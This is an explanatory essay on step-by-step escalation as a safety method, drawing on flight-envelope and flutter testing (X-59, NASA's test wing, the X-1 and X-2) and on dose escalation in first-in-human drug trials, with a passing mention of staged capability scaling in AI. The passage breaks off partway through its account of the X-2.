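# Step-by-step escalation in flight testing, first-in-human drug trials and AI development

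## What step-by-step escalation assumes

Step-by-step escalation is a way to find out how far a dangerous quantity can safely be raised. Testers start at a level they have good reason to think harmless, look at what happens, and raise the quantity only if nothing worrying has appeared. Test pilots use the method to find the speeds and altitudes at which a new aircraft can fly, and doctors use it to find tolerable doses of a new drug. Some developers of artificial intelligence now try to raise the capability of their models in stages. The quantity that testers raise, called the escalation variable, is airspeed for an aircraft, dose for a drug and perhaps the amount of training computation for an AI model. Between steps, somebody makes a go/no-go decision about whether to take the next one.

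An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it may fly, and extending that range is called envelope expansion. Test teams do this through test points, which are planned conditions, such as a speed at an altitude, at which the pilot flies a manoeuvre and instruments measure the response. *Test Point Flow*, a guide to running flight tests, divides each point into a setup, a procedure and a recovery, with criteria for passing from one to the next. The X-59, a research aircraft that Lockheed Martin built for NASA to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, went through envelope expansion in 2025 and 2026. On its first flight, on 28 October 2025, the pilot stayed at 230 mph and about 12,000 feet and kept the landing gear down (NASA, 2025). By the following March, the team was planning a fifth flight at up to 32,000 feet, as part of a block of flights that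 would go up to 43,000 feet and Mach 0.95, or 95 per cent of the speed of sound, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). The team reviewed its progress in late May before going supersonic (NASA, 2026). The aircraft then flew at about Mach 1.1 and 43,400 feet on 5 June, and reached its design condition of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June.

*Phase 1 trial of vamorolone, a first-in-class steroid* (Hoffman, Riddle and colleagues, 2018) describes a first-in-human trial, the first to give a new drug to people. Vamorolone is a steroid meant to calm inflammation without the side effects of older drugs such as prednisone. The starting dose, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, was based on a tenth of the NOAEL in mice (the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose that did no detectable harm in an animal study). The investigators raised the dose in roughly threefold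 steps to 20 mg/kg, two hundred times the starting dose. Each dose level had its own cohort, or group of participants, made up of eight healthy men, six on the drug and two on a placebo. In the first cohort, three men received their dose at least 48 hours before the other five, a precaution called sentinel dosing. A committee reviewed the results of each finished cohort before making its go/no-go decision. The protocol also contained stopping rules, which are conditions written in advance that halt escalation. These included a single serious adverse event that the principal investigator attributed to the drug, and severe side effects in the same organ system in three or more people in one cohort. The trial reached its top dose without triggering either of these rules.

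### Four conditions

For the method to protect anyone, four things have to be true:

1. The escalation variable tracks the hazard.
2. A warning comes before the disaster.
3. The warning arrives before the next step.
4. Someone can stop, and will.

Choosing a variable that tracks the hazard can be difficult. Test plans often go from low to high on whichever variable is easiest to name, and *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* (Jespersen, 2021) gives examples in which that order is dangerous. The T-6B trainer rolls slowly at low and medium speeds, so a pilot who follows the low-to-high order and starts a full roll with a small stick movement ends it in a steep dive. A larger first input would be safer. The T-38C jet has a region at high altitude and lower speed where careless throttle movements can put the engine out, and a plan that starts at low airspeed starts in that region.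 Jespersen, a Navy test pilot, still wants teams to think of the envelope first, but to reorder the test points as they learn.

The two supersonic flights of the X-59 show that the size of a step depends on the variable used to measure it. In a week, the aircraft went from Mach 1.1 at 43,400 feet to Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, where the air is only about 57 per cent as dense. Aerodynamic forces depend on dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed. In a standard atmosphere, dynamic pressure is slightly lower at the faster of these two conditions. The change was therefore a large step up for hazards that depend on Mach number, but not for those that depend on aerodynamic load. Drug trials face a similar problem, because harm may depend on how long people take a drug as well as on how much they take. Hoffman and colleagues therefore escalated single doses first,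 then ran a second escalation in which each participant took the drug daily for 14 days.

A warning also has to be visible. Flight-test engineers deliberately look for warnings. During the X-59's envelope expansion, NASA has pilots shake the structure to check its margin against flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy the aircraft in seconds. If a warning depends on an instrument, it is lost when the instrument fails. *Test Plan Author’s Guide* (Carlson, Liebmann and colleagues, 2022), a US Air Force handbook, therefore separates measurements needed for safety from those needed only for data. If a safety measurement drops out, the aircraft returns to base. If the loss affects only the data for one test point, the flight may continue with other work.

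Warnings are harder to see in drug trials, partly because people get headaches anyway. In the single-dose part of the vamorolone trial, the *lowest* dose had the most people with complaints, two out of six, and the highest dose had none. *Phase I dose-ascending, safety, and pharmacokinetics study of APC148* (Bolstad, Hovland and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-in-human trial of a drug that restores the effect of antibiotics on resistant bacteria. Three of the twelve people who received only placebo had adverse events. Cohorts are also small. Suppose that a dose causes a warning symptom in one person in ten. If six people take it, the chance that none of them has the symptom is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 per cent, so the committee would miss the warning more than half the time.

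### The gap and the step

Suppose that the warning always begins at a level of 100 and disaster always occurs at 112. Testers who go up in steps of 10 will get a warning before disaster, because the highest level they can reach without one is just under 100, and the next step takes them to just under 110. With steps of 15, they can go from 99 to 114 and reach disaster without a warning.

A team whose steps are too large can also avoid harm, because the same step from 90 lands on 105. If the last quiet level is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 15 units below 100, the step crosses the gap only from the top three, so the risk is one in five. The team can therefore complete several programmes in a row without learning that its steps are too large.

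If the warning begins at level W and disaster occurs at level D, a fixed step *s* is safe if *s* ≤ D − W. Drug trials usually multiply the dose instead, and multiplying by *r* is safe if *r* ≤ D/W. Doubling is safe only if D is at least twice W, and the threefold steps of the vamorolone trial required D to be at least three times W. Multiplied steps also get larger as the dose rises. The first step in that trial added 0.2 mg/kg and the last added more than 10 mg/kg.

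Nobody knows W or D before testing. A programme that ends without a warning, as vamorolone's did, leaves both unknown, so its clean record doesn't measure the gap between them. The calculations also assume that the first level is below W, which was not true in the 2006 TGN1412 trial.

### What delay does to the step

Suppose now that the warning takes three weeks to appear instead of appearing at once, and that the testers go up by 10 every week. They reach 105, which is above the warning level, and see nothing. A week later they go to 115, already past the disaster level of 112, and a week after that to 125. If they decide on the next step just before the warning from 105 appears, they go to 135 as well. By the time they see the warning, they have in effect taken a single step of 30 or 40 from 95, the last level below the warning level.

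If the testers take *k* further steps in the meantime, the safe limits become (*k* + 1)*s* ≤ D − W for fixed steps and *r* to the power *k* + 1 ≤ D/W for multiplied ones. With W at 100 and D at 112 for the fixed steps, that gives:

| Further steps before the warning appears | Largest safe fixed step | Margin D/W needed for doubling | Margin D/W needed for tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
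| 2 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 81 |

Fixed steps degrade in proportion to the delay, and multiplied steps degrade exponentially.

The remedy is to wait, and trials differ widely in how long they do. In the vamorolone trial, the committee decided only after the previous cohort had completed every scheduled safety visit. *TRUE-1*, the protocol for a trial in Kenya of unithiol as a snakebite treatment, lengthens the waits as the dose rises: 24 hours between the sentinel and the other participants in one cohort, 72 hours in the next, and at least a week before the following cohort starts. *A phase 1, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose escalation study* reports on SHR-1905, a long-acting injected drug, at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 600 mg. The committee could approve the next dose on 15 days of data. Once the investigators saw how long the drug stayed in the body, they extended follow-up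 from day 113 to day 253, but this could not protect people who had already received the higher doses. At the minimum interval, a side effect that took two months to appear in the 50 mg cohort would have been discovered after other people had received 400 mg. However, waiting 253 days at each of the five levels would have taken about three and a half years, and the whole trial took sixteen months.

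Flight testing mostly has quicker feedback. In the F-15 flights NASA (2026) describes, a test conductor gives the pilot one task at a time while engineers in a control room watch the readings. But the team downloads the full data only after landing, and if a second flight is due that day, they start preparing for it immediately. A finding that needs analysis on the ground can therefore come after the next flight.

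### Stopping

The X-59's second flight, on 20 March 2026, was to last an hour and expand the flight envelope to 20,000 feet, according to AIN's *NASA Second X-59 Flight Cut Short from Warning Light* (2026). A few minutes after take-off, the pilot, Jim Less, saw a system warning and turned back, landing after nine minutes. NASA (2026) traced the false warning to incorrectly installed instrumentation. Officials still called the early landing the correct decision, as AVweb's *NASA X-59 Second Flight Ends Early After In-Flight Warning* reported, and the aircraft flew again six days later.

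That stop was a minor setback. Others are far more serious, and the people who would have to order them may also be the people who most want to carry on, so both fields try to decide beforehand who has authority. Under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order of the US aviation regulator, the pilot or engineer who will fly a medium-risk test may not approve its risk plan, and a high-risk test needs a manager's signature. The agency can halt a test whenever it thinks the testing is unsafe. Drug trials rely more on the protocol. *Who is a ‘healthy subject’?*, a consensus paper on phase I trials, recommends stopping rules for the whole trial, each cohort and each individual.

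A stopping rule need not be final. *Safety, tolerability, pharmacokinetics, and immunogenicity of an anti-SARS-CoV-2 monoclonal antibody HFB30132A* describes a trial of a COVID-19 antibody that raised the dose once, from 1,000 to 2,000 mg. Two severe reactions linked to the drug would have paused escalation while a committee found out who had received it and decided whether to continue. The effect of stopping also varies by field. A pilot can slow down after a warning, but a trial participant cannot undo a dose already taken, so a halt mainly protects people who have not yet received theirs.

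### From one safe level to the next

Six men took 1 mg/kg of vamorolone without serious harm. Using that result to judge the risk of 3 mg/kg requires a model of how the body's exposure to the drug changes with dose and how harm changes with exposure.

Exposure often does rise predictably with dose. Hoffman and colleagues found that total exposure, the blood concentration added up over time, rose in proportion to dose. Bolstad and colleagues fitted their results to a power law, exposure = *a* × dose^*b*, where *b* = 1 means strict proportion. They found that *b* was 1.04 for peak concentration and 0.98 for total exposure. From 50 to 760 mg, a fifteenfold rise in dose, the peak rose about sixteenfold and the total about thirteenfold. An exposure limit can also determine the size of a step. When one participant at 650 mg came close to the estimated maximum exposure for the trial, the investigators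 raised the next dose by only 17 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the previous step. They did so even though all the adverse events in the trial were mild.

Harm is harder to predict from exposure than exposure is from dose. A drug's effect may increase slowly over a wide range of concentrations and then steeply. Even if blood levels rise in proportion to dose, researchers can't use them to predict where the steep increase begins.

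For aircraft, the model is a simulator and a set of calculations. After the X-59's nine-minute flight, Less said that it had been just like the simulator. That is good news chiefly because the next test point depends on the same predictions. Engineers have less basis for predicting how an unusual design will behave. Hicks, Cooper and Sefic explain in *Flight Test Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* that a forward-swept-wing configuration nobody had flown before required a precise approach to envelope expansion. Divergence, in which air loads twist a wing further than its stiffness can resist, was a particular concern. Flutter is hard to predict even for ordinary shapes. Lind and Brenner (2003) point out in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* that clearing an aircraft would cost far less if engineers could safely and accurately predict the speed at which flutter begins.

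## How aircraft are cleared to their highest speed: flutter testing

A wing can vibrate in several patterns, called modes, each with its own frequency. For example, it can bend up and down along its length, or twist so that its front edge rises and falls. At low speeds these vibrations die away because the structure and the surrounding air absorb their energy. In the classical form of flutter, bending and twisting start to occur at the same frequency, and the air supplies more energy than the vibration loses.

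The timing matters because lift depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the front edge is tilted up whenever the wing moves up, and down whenever it moves down, the change in lift always pushes the wing the way it is already going. Suppose that a piece of wing with area S moves up and down by a distance h₀ and twists by an angle θ₀, with the twist ahead of the up-and-down motion by a phase angle φ. If lift responds instantly, the energy that the wing gains from the air in each cycle is

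E = π q S c h₀ (θ₀ sin φ − ωh₀/V)

where q is dynamic pressure, V is airspeed, c is the rate at which lift grows with angle, and ω is the frequency in radians per second. The twisting contributes θ₀ sin φ, and the air's resistance to the up-and-down motion contributes ωh₀/V. Higher speed makes q larger and ωh₀/V smaller. It also changes the frequencies of the modes and the phase between them, so a harmless combination at one speed can be dangerous at another.

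The damping ratio measures how quickly a vibration dies away. At a ratio of 0.05, each swing is about 27 per cent smaller than the one before. At zero, the vibration stays the same size. At minus 0.05, a vibration of 16 cycles per second (16 Hz) would grow about 150-fold in one second if the structure lasted that long. The flutter speed is the speed at which the damping of one mode reaches zero. Testers look for a fall in damping as a warning that the aircraft is approaching that speed.

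### Von Schlippe's method

Early test pilots flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed, and engineers judged whether the structure was stable. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, dates the first formal flutter test to 1935, when the German engineer Von Schlippe began to approach maximum speed in steps. Von Schlippe shook the aircraft with a spinning, off-centre weight at one of the structure's natural frequencies, recorded how far the structure moved, and repeated the measurement at a higher speed. At a natural frequency, the movement is inversely proportional to damping, so in theory it becomes infinite at the flutter speed, where damping reaches zero. A plot of movement against airspeed therefore steepens before flutter, so testers can estimate the flutter speed without reaching it.

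The method worked on several German aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during a test. Kehoe says the probable causes were inadequate shaking and recording equipment. American engineers tried the same technique on a Cessna AT-8 in 1941, and their plot shows that they only just avoided destructive flutter.

### A modern clearance programme

Testers still shake the aircraft, measure the response and analyse it for stability, but they now start with a computer model, long before the first flight. Dave Staples, a flutter specialist at Textron Aviation, described this process in a talk on the Cessna SkyCourier, a twin-engined turboprop. The model represents the wings, fuselage and control surfaces as beams with a given mass and stiffness. For each loading and altitude, it predicts how the frequency and damping of every vibration mode change with speed. Certification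 took about 1,700 runs of the model. About two thirds of a typical flutter report deals with failures, such as a disconnected control surface or a broken de-icing system.

The ground vibration test comes next. Engineers attached 330 accelerometers to the SkyCourier and shook it with electromagnetic shakers to find its natural frequencies. Frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so they could work out the stiffness from the frequencies and the weights of the parts. They wanted the model to match the lowest frequencies to within 5 per cent, which, because of the square root, means an error of about 10 per cent in stiffness. The test shows whether the model is accurate, and engineers then rely on the model when they clear the aircraft to dive. Staples warns against treating the test itself as permission to fly fast.

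From the first flight, which is flown at low speed, the flutter team monitors the aircraft's signals by radio. The structure has to be made to vibrate at each test point. The simplest method is for the pilot to rap the controls, which works well up to about 15 Hz in Textron's aircraft. For higher frequencies, the SkyCourier carried small fixed vanes, each with a slotted cylinder spinning behind it to produce a regularly repeating force.

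A flutter test that shakes the aircraft too weakly can miss the warning signs, so passing it is little evidence of safety. Kehoe describes a test in the 1950s in which pilots struck the rudder controls without causing flutter, but small rockets on the same structure then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, a Transavia PL12, a small Australian aircraft, passed flutter tests that used only control pulses and natural turbulence as excitation. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

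Once the structure is vibrating, accelerometers send the response to the ground, where computers estimate the frequency and damping of each mode. Engineers plot these values, compare them with the model and extend the trend to the next test point. If the predicted damping is acceptable, the test director clears the aircraft to fly at that point. Flutter testing took 489 sweeps through the frequency range for the F-14 fighter and 177 for the Gulfstream III business jet.

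The measurements also get harder as the aircraft gets faster. The SkyCourier has so much drag that it had to descend even to reach its maximum operating speed. Near its dive speed it was losing about 8,000 feet a minute, and jets can approach 30,000 feet a minute. A crew may have only a short time at the right speed and need a separate dive for each measurement. Kehoe considers the acceleration between test points the most critical part of the process. During the acceleration, engineers watch the raw signals and rely on experience, because nobody is calculating the damping yet.

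### Dynamic pressure and Mach number

A plan that only raised airspeed would put some test points in the wrong order. The air loads behind flutter grow with dynamic pressure, q = ½ρV². At sea level, the air density ρ is 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre in the standard atmosphere, so at 250 m/s

q = ½ × 1.225 × 250² ≈ 38,300 pascals.

At 10 km, ρ is 0.414, so the aircraft has to fly at about 430 m/s to reach the same dynamic pressure. At 250 m/s, the dynamic pressure would be only about a third as high. Engineers therefore often use equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would give the same dynamic pressure. An aircraft flying at 430 m/s at 10 km has an equivalent airspeed of 250 m/s.

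But these two conditions have very different Mach numbers. Sound travels at about 340 m/s at sea level and 300 m/s at 10 km, so the aircraft is at Mach 0.73 in the first case and Mach 1.44 in the second. Around Mach 1, shock waves form on the wings and tail and change the size and timing of the air loads. A flutter mode that is well damped at Mach 0.73 may therefore be dangerous at another Mach number, even at the same dynamic pressure.

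Testers choose test points that cover a range of both dynamic pressure and Mach number. They can descend at a constant Mach number, in which case dynamic pressure rises in proportion to air pressure, increasing by about half between 20,000 and 10,000 feet. They can also accelerate at a constant altitude, which raises both dynamic pressure and Mach number. Kehoe writes that tests usually proceed in order of increasing dynamic pressure and Mach number.

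Mach number can also change without the pilot doing anything. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so an aircraft that dives into a colder layer can suddenly be at a higher Mach number than planned. Textron's crews map temperature and wind layers as they climb to avoid taking a larger step than intended. This was less of a problem for the SkyCourier, which stays below about Mach 0.5. The team tested two versions of it in three flights, whereas Staples says a jet usually takes many flights over a couple of weeks.

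### Predicting flutter from slower flights

The most common way to predict flutter speed is to plot damping against speed and extend the curve to zero damping. This works when damping falls gradually. Testers could check the method directly on an F-16 carrying a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, because its vibration stopped growing at a limited size, which made it safe to fly to zero damping. A straight line through the earlier measurements closely predicted the speed at which damping reached zero.

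A sudden fall in damping is harder to detect in time. Suppose that damping is 0.050 at 400 knots, 0.048 at 420 and 0.046 at 440. A straight line through these values reaches zero at 900 knots. But if damping is 0.045 at 450 knots and then falls by 0.009 with each additional knot, flutter begins at 455. A team that goes from 440 to 460 knots meets it between two test points, although the earlier measurements gave no reason to stop. The gap between warning and disaster is about 5 knots, while the step is 20. Kehoe doubted that the techniques of 1995 could predict such changes accurately and early enough.

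N. H. Zimmerman and J. T. Weissenburger proposed a different quantity in 1964. Their flutter margin combines the frequencies and damping of two modes in a single number that should change more smoothly. If the modes have frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, in radians per second, and vibrations in them decay at rates β₁ and β₂, write A = (ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 and B = (β₁ + β₂)/2. The margin is then

F = [A + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂[(ω₁² + ω₂²)/2 + 2B²] − [A(β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁) + 2B²]²

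F is positive while both modes are stable and becomes zero when either decay rate does. When the decay rates are small and nearly equal, F is close to A², so it shrinks as the two frequencies approach each other, even if damping still looks adequate. In theory, under certain assumptions, F equals f₀ + f₁q + f₂q², where q is dynamic pressure. Engineers can fit this curve to three or more test points and find the value of q at which it reaches zero. They need good measurements of both modes and must choose the right pair of modes.

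The flutterometer, a tool that NASA researchers developed, starts instead from a theoretical model of the aircraft. At each test point, it compares the predicted and measured responses to shaking. If they differ, it widens the model's range of uncertainty until that range covers the measured response. It then calculates the highest speed at which the aircraft would remain stable across the whole range. This worst-case flutter speed is available from the first good measurement. *Improved Flight Test Procedures for Flutter Clearance* reports that when researchers calculated worst-case margins for an F/A-18 in flight, they found that flutter might occur closer to the flight envelope than earlier estimates suggested.

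### The Aerostructures Test Wing

Researchers rarely learn how accurate such flutter predictions are, because flutter tests are meant to stop before flutter begins. In 2001, NASA built a wing to test the predictions. The Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches long and weighed 2.66 pounds, with a fibreglass skin, a foam core and a carbon-fibre boom at the tip. An F-15 carried it on a fixture under the fuselage. In *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer*, Lind, Voracek and colleagues explain that they designed the wing to flutter near Mach 0.80 at 10,000 feet, well within the F-15's limits, and avoided large metal parts that could damage the aircraft when the wing broke.

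On the ground, the wing's bending mode had a frequency of 14 Hz and its twisting mode 22 Hz. In the air, electrically driven patches on its surface shook it at frequencies from 5 to 35 Hz. The team flew 21 test points on four flights that April, always in order of increasing dynamic pressure, and made predictions as they went. All speeds here are equivalent airspeeds in knots:

| Flight | Fastest test point | Prediction from damping | Prediction from flutterometer |
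|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | No reasonable value | 405 |
| 2 | 356 | Widely scattered at first, reasonable after 350 | 405 |
| 3 | 438 | About 460 | 405 |
| 4 | 445 | 470 | 405 |

The wing fluttered at about 460 knots. Damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, so extrapolation could not predict the flutter speed during the first flight or most of the second. After that it was quite accurate, although different ways of extending the curve gave predictions up to 30 knots apart. The flutterometer gave a useful limit immediately, but 170 knots of further testing did not change it because the team had programmed the tool so that uncertainty could grow but not shrink.

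For this wing, the first clear warning came about 110 knots before disaster, which left room for several more test points. Even so, the last prediction from damping, made at 445 knots, put flutter 25 knots away when it was about 15 knots away. The error was only 2 per cent of the flutter speed, but it was about two-thirds of the remaining margin.

Flutter began while the pilot was slowly accelerating beyond the last test point. The control room knew that flutter was close and called for an abort as soon as it started, but saying the words took about two seconds, and by then the boom and roughly a fifth of the test wing had broken off. The F-15 was unharmed, but the team had hoped to save the wing.

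*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared five methods of predicting flutter speed, including the flutter margin, on the same flights. When Lind used only the points flown at a single Mach number, the flutter margin gave no valid speed at Mach 0.70 or below. At Mach 0.80, the flutter margin predicted 870 feet per second and the damping method predicted 882, against a true value of 871. At Mach 0.65, one method based on the wing's response to turbulence predicted 2,867 feet per second, nearly four times the reference value of 749.

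Lind blames the poor results at low speed mainly on the data. The bending mode often responded too weakly to measure, and only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable damping value. The curve-fitting methods needed three good points at each Mach number and sometimes had two or fewer. The two frequencies also stayed apart until very close to flutter, so one of the early signs that the flutter margin method can use was missing.

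The flutterometer's predictions were 1 to 2 per cent below the reference speed at every Mach number. The comparison favoured the flutterometer, which is a model-based method, because the wing actually fluttered only near Mach 0.8 and the reference speeds for the other Mach numbers came partly from the behaviour of a model. The researchers later improved the flutterometer until its predictions from any test point were accurate to within 10 knots, but they already had the flight data and knew the answer.

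Lind recommends using the flutterometer at low speed, then relying more on damping and other flight data as the aircraft nears the worst-case limit. This would have worked on this wing, because damping began to fall at 350 knots, below the flutterometer's limit of 405 knots. It would work much less well on a wing whose damping stayed level until a few knots before flutter.

### The margin that certification requires

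An ordinary test programme stops well before the flutter speed. US rules for large transport aircraft start from the design dive speed, the highest speed the aircraft is designed for. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) states that the aircraft must be free from flutter at equivalent airspeeds up to 15 per cent beyond its dive limits, both at constant altitude and at constant Mach number. This is a margin of about 32 per cent in dynamic pressure. In the 1940s, the rule was 20 per cent in speed, or 44 per cent in dynamic pressure. Staples gives 20 per cent as the present margin for the smaller aircraft covered by Part 23 of the regulations.

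One option in eCFR's *Design airspeeds* adds a further margin by limiting the design cruising speed to 80 per cent of the dive speed. An aircraft that just met both requirements would be free from flutter up to 1.44 times its design cruising speed, where the dynamic pressure is about twice as high.

Flight tests go as far as the dive speed and check that damping doesn't fall sharply on the way. Pilots don't have to fly the last 15 per cent above that, and some of it is physically out of reach. Raising equivalent airspeed at a constant Mach number means descending, and the FAA notes that some of the required combinations of airspeed and Mach number lie below sea level. The evidence for this range comes from the model. Staples wants the model to be conservative rather than perfectly accurate, so that it predicts less damping than the aircraft shows in flight.

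With a 15 per cent margin, a wing that flutters at 460 knots, like the NASA wing, could have a dive speed of at most 400 knots. Testers flying to 400 would have passed the point where damping began to fall and would still have been 60 knots below the flutter speed. If damping had instead collapsed in the last few knots before 460, they would have seen no drop in damping at 400, and the model would have been their only evidence that the margin existed.

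The rule also requires manufacturers to consider failures such as a cracked engine support, unbalanced fuel or ice from a faulty de-icing system. The required speed range is smaller for these cases, extending to the dive limits or to a boundary based on 15 per cent above cruising speed, whichever is higher at a given altitude.

### Flying past the flutter speed

Designers usually raise the speed at which flutter begins by stiffening the wings or redistributing their mass. But stiff wings are heavy, and long, light ones would save fuel. A computer can instead add the missing damping by using sensors to detect the vibration and moving control surfaces to oppose it.

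The X-56A was an unpiloted aircraft built to test this idea. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *X-56A demonstrator achieves successful first flight* describes a design with several instabilities inside its flight envelope, which the flight control system had to manage. The wings were interchangeable, so operators could prove the basic systems with a stiff set, whose flutter speed lay beyond the envelope, before fitting flexible wings that would flutter at speeds the aircraft could easily reach. In 2018 and 2019, the X-56A flew faster than its open-loop flutter speed, the speed at which it would have fluttered without active control. The controls suppressed the vibration, which NASA says made research on the flexible wings possible.

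Such an aircraft, unlike an ordinary one, depends on its control system to prevent flutter. If the system fails above the open-loop flutter speed, damping becomes negative at once, and slowing down may take longer than the two seconds it took the NASA test wing to break. For transport aircraft whose stability relies on the stiffness or damping of the control system, the FAA therefore asks manufacturers to consider the loss of two hydraulic systems or two electrical systems, however improbable they calculate it to be.

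## From the X-1 to the X-2: small steps and skipped steps in rocket aircraft

In the 1940s, aircraft that dived close to the speed of sound could become uncontrollable or lose their tails. On 27 September 1946, the British test pilot Geoffrey de Havilland died when his tailless D.H. 108 began pitching violently at Mach 0.875 and broke up. He was below 8,000 feet, in dense air. His death gave American researchers another reason to do such tests at high altitude, where dynamic pressure is lower at the same Mach number.

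The Bell X-1 was a small rocket plane that a bomber carried up and dropped. The Air Force shared the work of testing it with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which later became NASA. According to a history of flight research published by NASA (2023), they agreed in June 1947 that the Air Force would try to reach Mach 1.1 as quickly as was prudent, while the NACA would use a second X-1 for slower, more detailed measurements. The NACA's pilots first passed Mach 1 in March 1948, according to NASA, almost five months after the Air Force.

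### The X-1 in 1947

Bell's own pilots had flown the X-1 to about Mach 0.8. Chuck Yeager of the Air Force went on from there:

| Date in 1947 | Highest Mach number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 0.85 | First powered flight by Yeager |
| 4 September | About 0.89 | Telemetry failed, so the flight had to be repeated |
| 10 September | 0.91 | Stability and control tests |
| 12 September | 0.92 | Tests of the tail controls and of buffeting |
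| 8 October | About 0.94 | The elevator stopped working |
| 10 October | 0.94 on the cockpit dial, 0.997 after analysis | Frost blinded the canopy, and other pilots talked Yeager down |
| 14 October | 1.06 | First supersonic flight |

After each flight, NACA engineers studied the recordings for signs that the aircraft was losing stability or control, and went over the results with Yeager and his flight engineer, Jack Ridley. They had less and less data to compare the results with. Wind-tunnel data was reliable only up to about Mach 0.85, and data from small models mounted on the wings of diving fighters was useful only up to about Mach 0.93. Walter Williams, who led the NACA team, later recalled "a very lonely feeling as we began to run out of data".

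On 8 October, Yeager pulled back on the control wheel and nothing happened. *In General Yeager’s words* gives his speed as Mach 0.94, while *The History of Chuck Yeager* gives 0.925. He turned off the engine, and control returned as the aircraft slowed. Yeager told the Academy of Achievement that a shock wave had formed on the tail at about Mach 0.88 and moved backwards as he went faster. At Mach 0.94 it reached the hinge of the elevator, the flap on the horizontal tail that raises or lowers the nose, and made the elevator useless.

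Bell had expected the aircraft's balance to change near Mach 1 and had made the whole horizontal tail adjustable in flight. Yeager and Ridley tested this mechanism on the ground, and Yeager then repeated the flight that had gone wrong, using the adjustable tail for control. The problem on the earlier flight was a useful warning because he could undo it by slowing down, and the team found a cause and a remedy before going faster.

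The speed readings were more worrying. On the night of 10 October, engineers compared radar tracking with the onboard recordings and found that Yeager had been at Mach 0.997 when his dial showed 0.94. The error was larger than any step he had taken since August. Williams feared that overconfidence would now lead the Air Force to rush and lose the aircraft and its pilot.

Before the flight on 14 October, Williams and a colleague told Yeager not to exceed Mach 0.96 on the dial unless he was certain from the aircraft's behaviour that it was safe. Yeager shut down two of the four rocket chambers to check how the X-1 was handling, then relit one. The needle reached about 0.98, then jumped off the scale. The X-1 stayed above the speed of sound for about 20 seconds.

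### The X-1A

By late 1953, a NACA pilot had flown a Navy rocket plane to Mach 2. *Wild Ride in the Bell X-1A* describes the rivalry that followed as the fiftieth anniversary of powered flight approached on 17 December. The Air Force's contender was the X-1A, a longer X-1 with more fuel. Bell's engineers thought it could reach Mach 2.5 but warned Yeager not to exceed Mach 2.3, according to This Day in Aviation.

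Yeager had reached about Mach 1.9 on 8 December. Four days later he reached Mach 2.44, and the X-1A tumbled out of control after he shut down the engine. It fell nearly 50,000 feet in 70 seconds. The recordings in NASA's *Yeager's Mach 2.44 Flight in the X-1A* show the load reaching 8 g twice, and Yeager's helmet struck the canopy and cracked it. He recovered from an inverted spin and landed safely.

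NASA attributes the tumble to a fall in directional stability, the tendency of an aircraft to point into the oncoming air like a weathervane. The step from Mach 1.9 to Mach 2.44 was large, but the engineers had also given Yeager a specific warning, which proved correct. When the elevator problem first appeared in 1947, he could reverse it by slowing down, but he could not do that this time.

### How inertial coupling works

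The fall in stability had allowed a motion called inertial coupling. Many of the new supersonic aircraft had short wings and most of their weight in a long fuselage, like a dumb-bell with a weight at the nose and another at the tail. If the nose points slightly away from the axis the aircraft is rolling around, the two weights tend to swing outwards and turn the fuselage further from that axis. The tail resists this by pushing the nose back.

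The outward effect grows with the square of the roll rate, while the push from the tail does not depend on roll rate. There is therefore a critical rate at which the tail can no longer hold the nose in line. In a simplified theory that leaves out damping, the critical rate for a sideways swing is

p = ω √[I_z/(I_y − I_x)]

where ω is the frequency, in radians per second, at which the nose would swing from side to side if the aircraft were not rolling. I_x, I_y and I_z measure how strongly the aircraft's mass resists rotation in roll, pitch and yaw. A similar formula applies to pitch, and the aircraft becomes unstable at the lower of the two rates. For the F-100A fighter, the square root is about 1.19. Because ω is proportional to the square root of directional stability, losing three quarters of that stability halves the safe roll rate for a sideways swing.

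William Phillips of the NACA published this theory in 1948. *Coupling Dynamics in Aircraft* (Day, 1997) recounts how it became essential reading for the industry after several aircraft went out of control. One was the X-3, a jet research aircraft that Joe Walker flew for the NACA on 27 October 1954. According to NASA, Walker rolled it sharply at Mach 0.92, and its nose swung 20 degrees in pitch and 16 degrees sideways. He regained control after five seconds, then accelerated past Mach 1 and tried another sharp roll. This time the load went from −6.7 g to +7 g, and the fuselage reached its design strength limit. The NACA decided not to repeat the test. The Air Force also lost two F-100As to the same problem, which a larger tail eventually cured.

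### Apt's flight in the X-2

The X-2 was a swept-wing rocket plane built to study heating and control at high speed. NASA's *Bell X-2 Starbuster* (2003) lists its progress: Mach 0.95 in November 1955, then 1.40 in April 1956, 2.53 in May and 2.87 on 23 July. According to NASA, the Air Force delayed handing the aircraft to the NACA because it hoped to reach Mach 3. It obtained an extension to qualify another pilot, Captain Milburn Apt, and to attempt that speed. Day, the NACA's project engineer for the X-2, gives the final deadline as 1 October. Apt made his first rocket flight on 27 September.

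The engineers already had strong reasons to worry about turns at high speed. Pilots had made the small control movements needed to measure stability only up to Mach 2.4. At that speed directional stability was dangerously low, and theory predicted that it would keep falling. Day had also turned an analogue computer into a flight simulator. At a simulated Mach 3, attempts to bank either did nothing or rolled the aircraft the wrong way, and violent motions followed.

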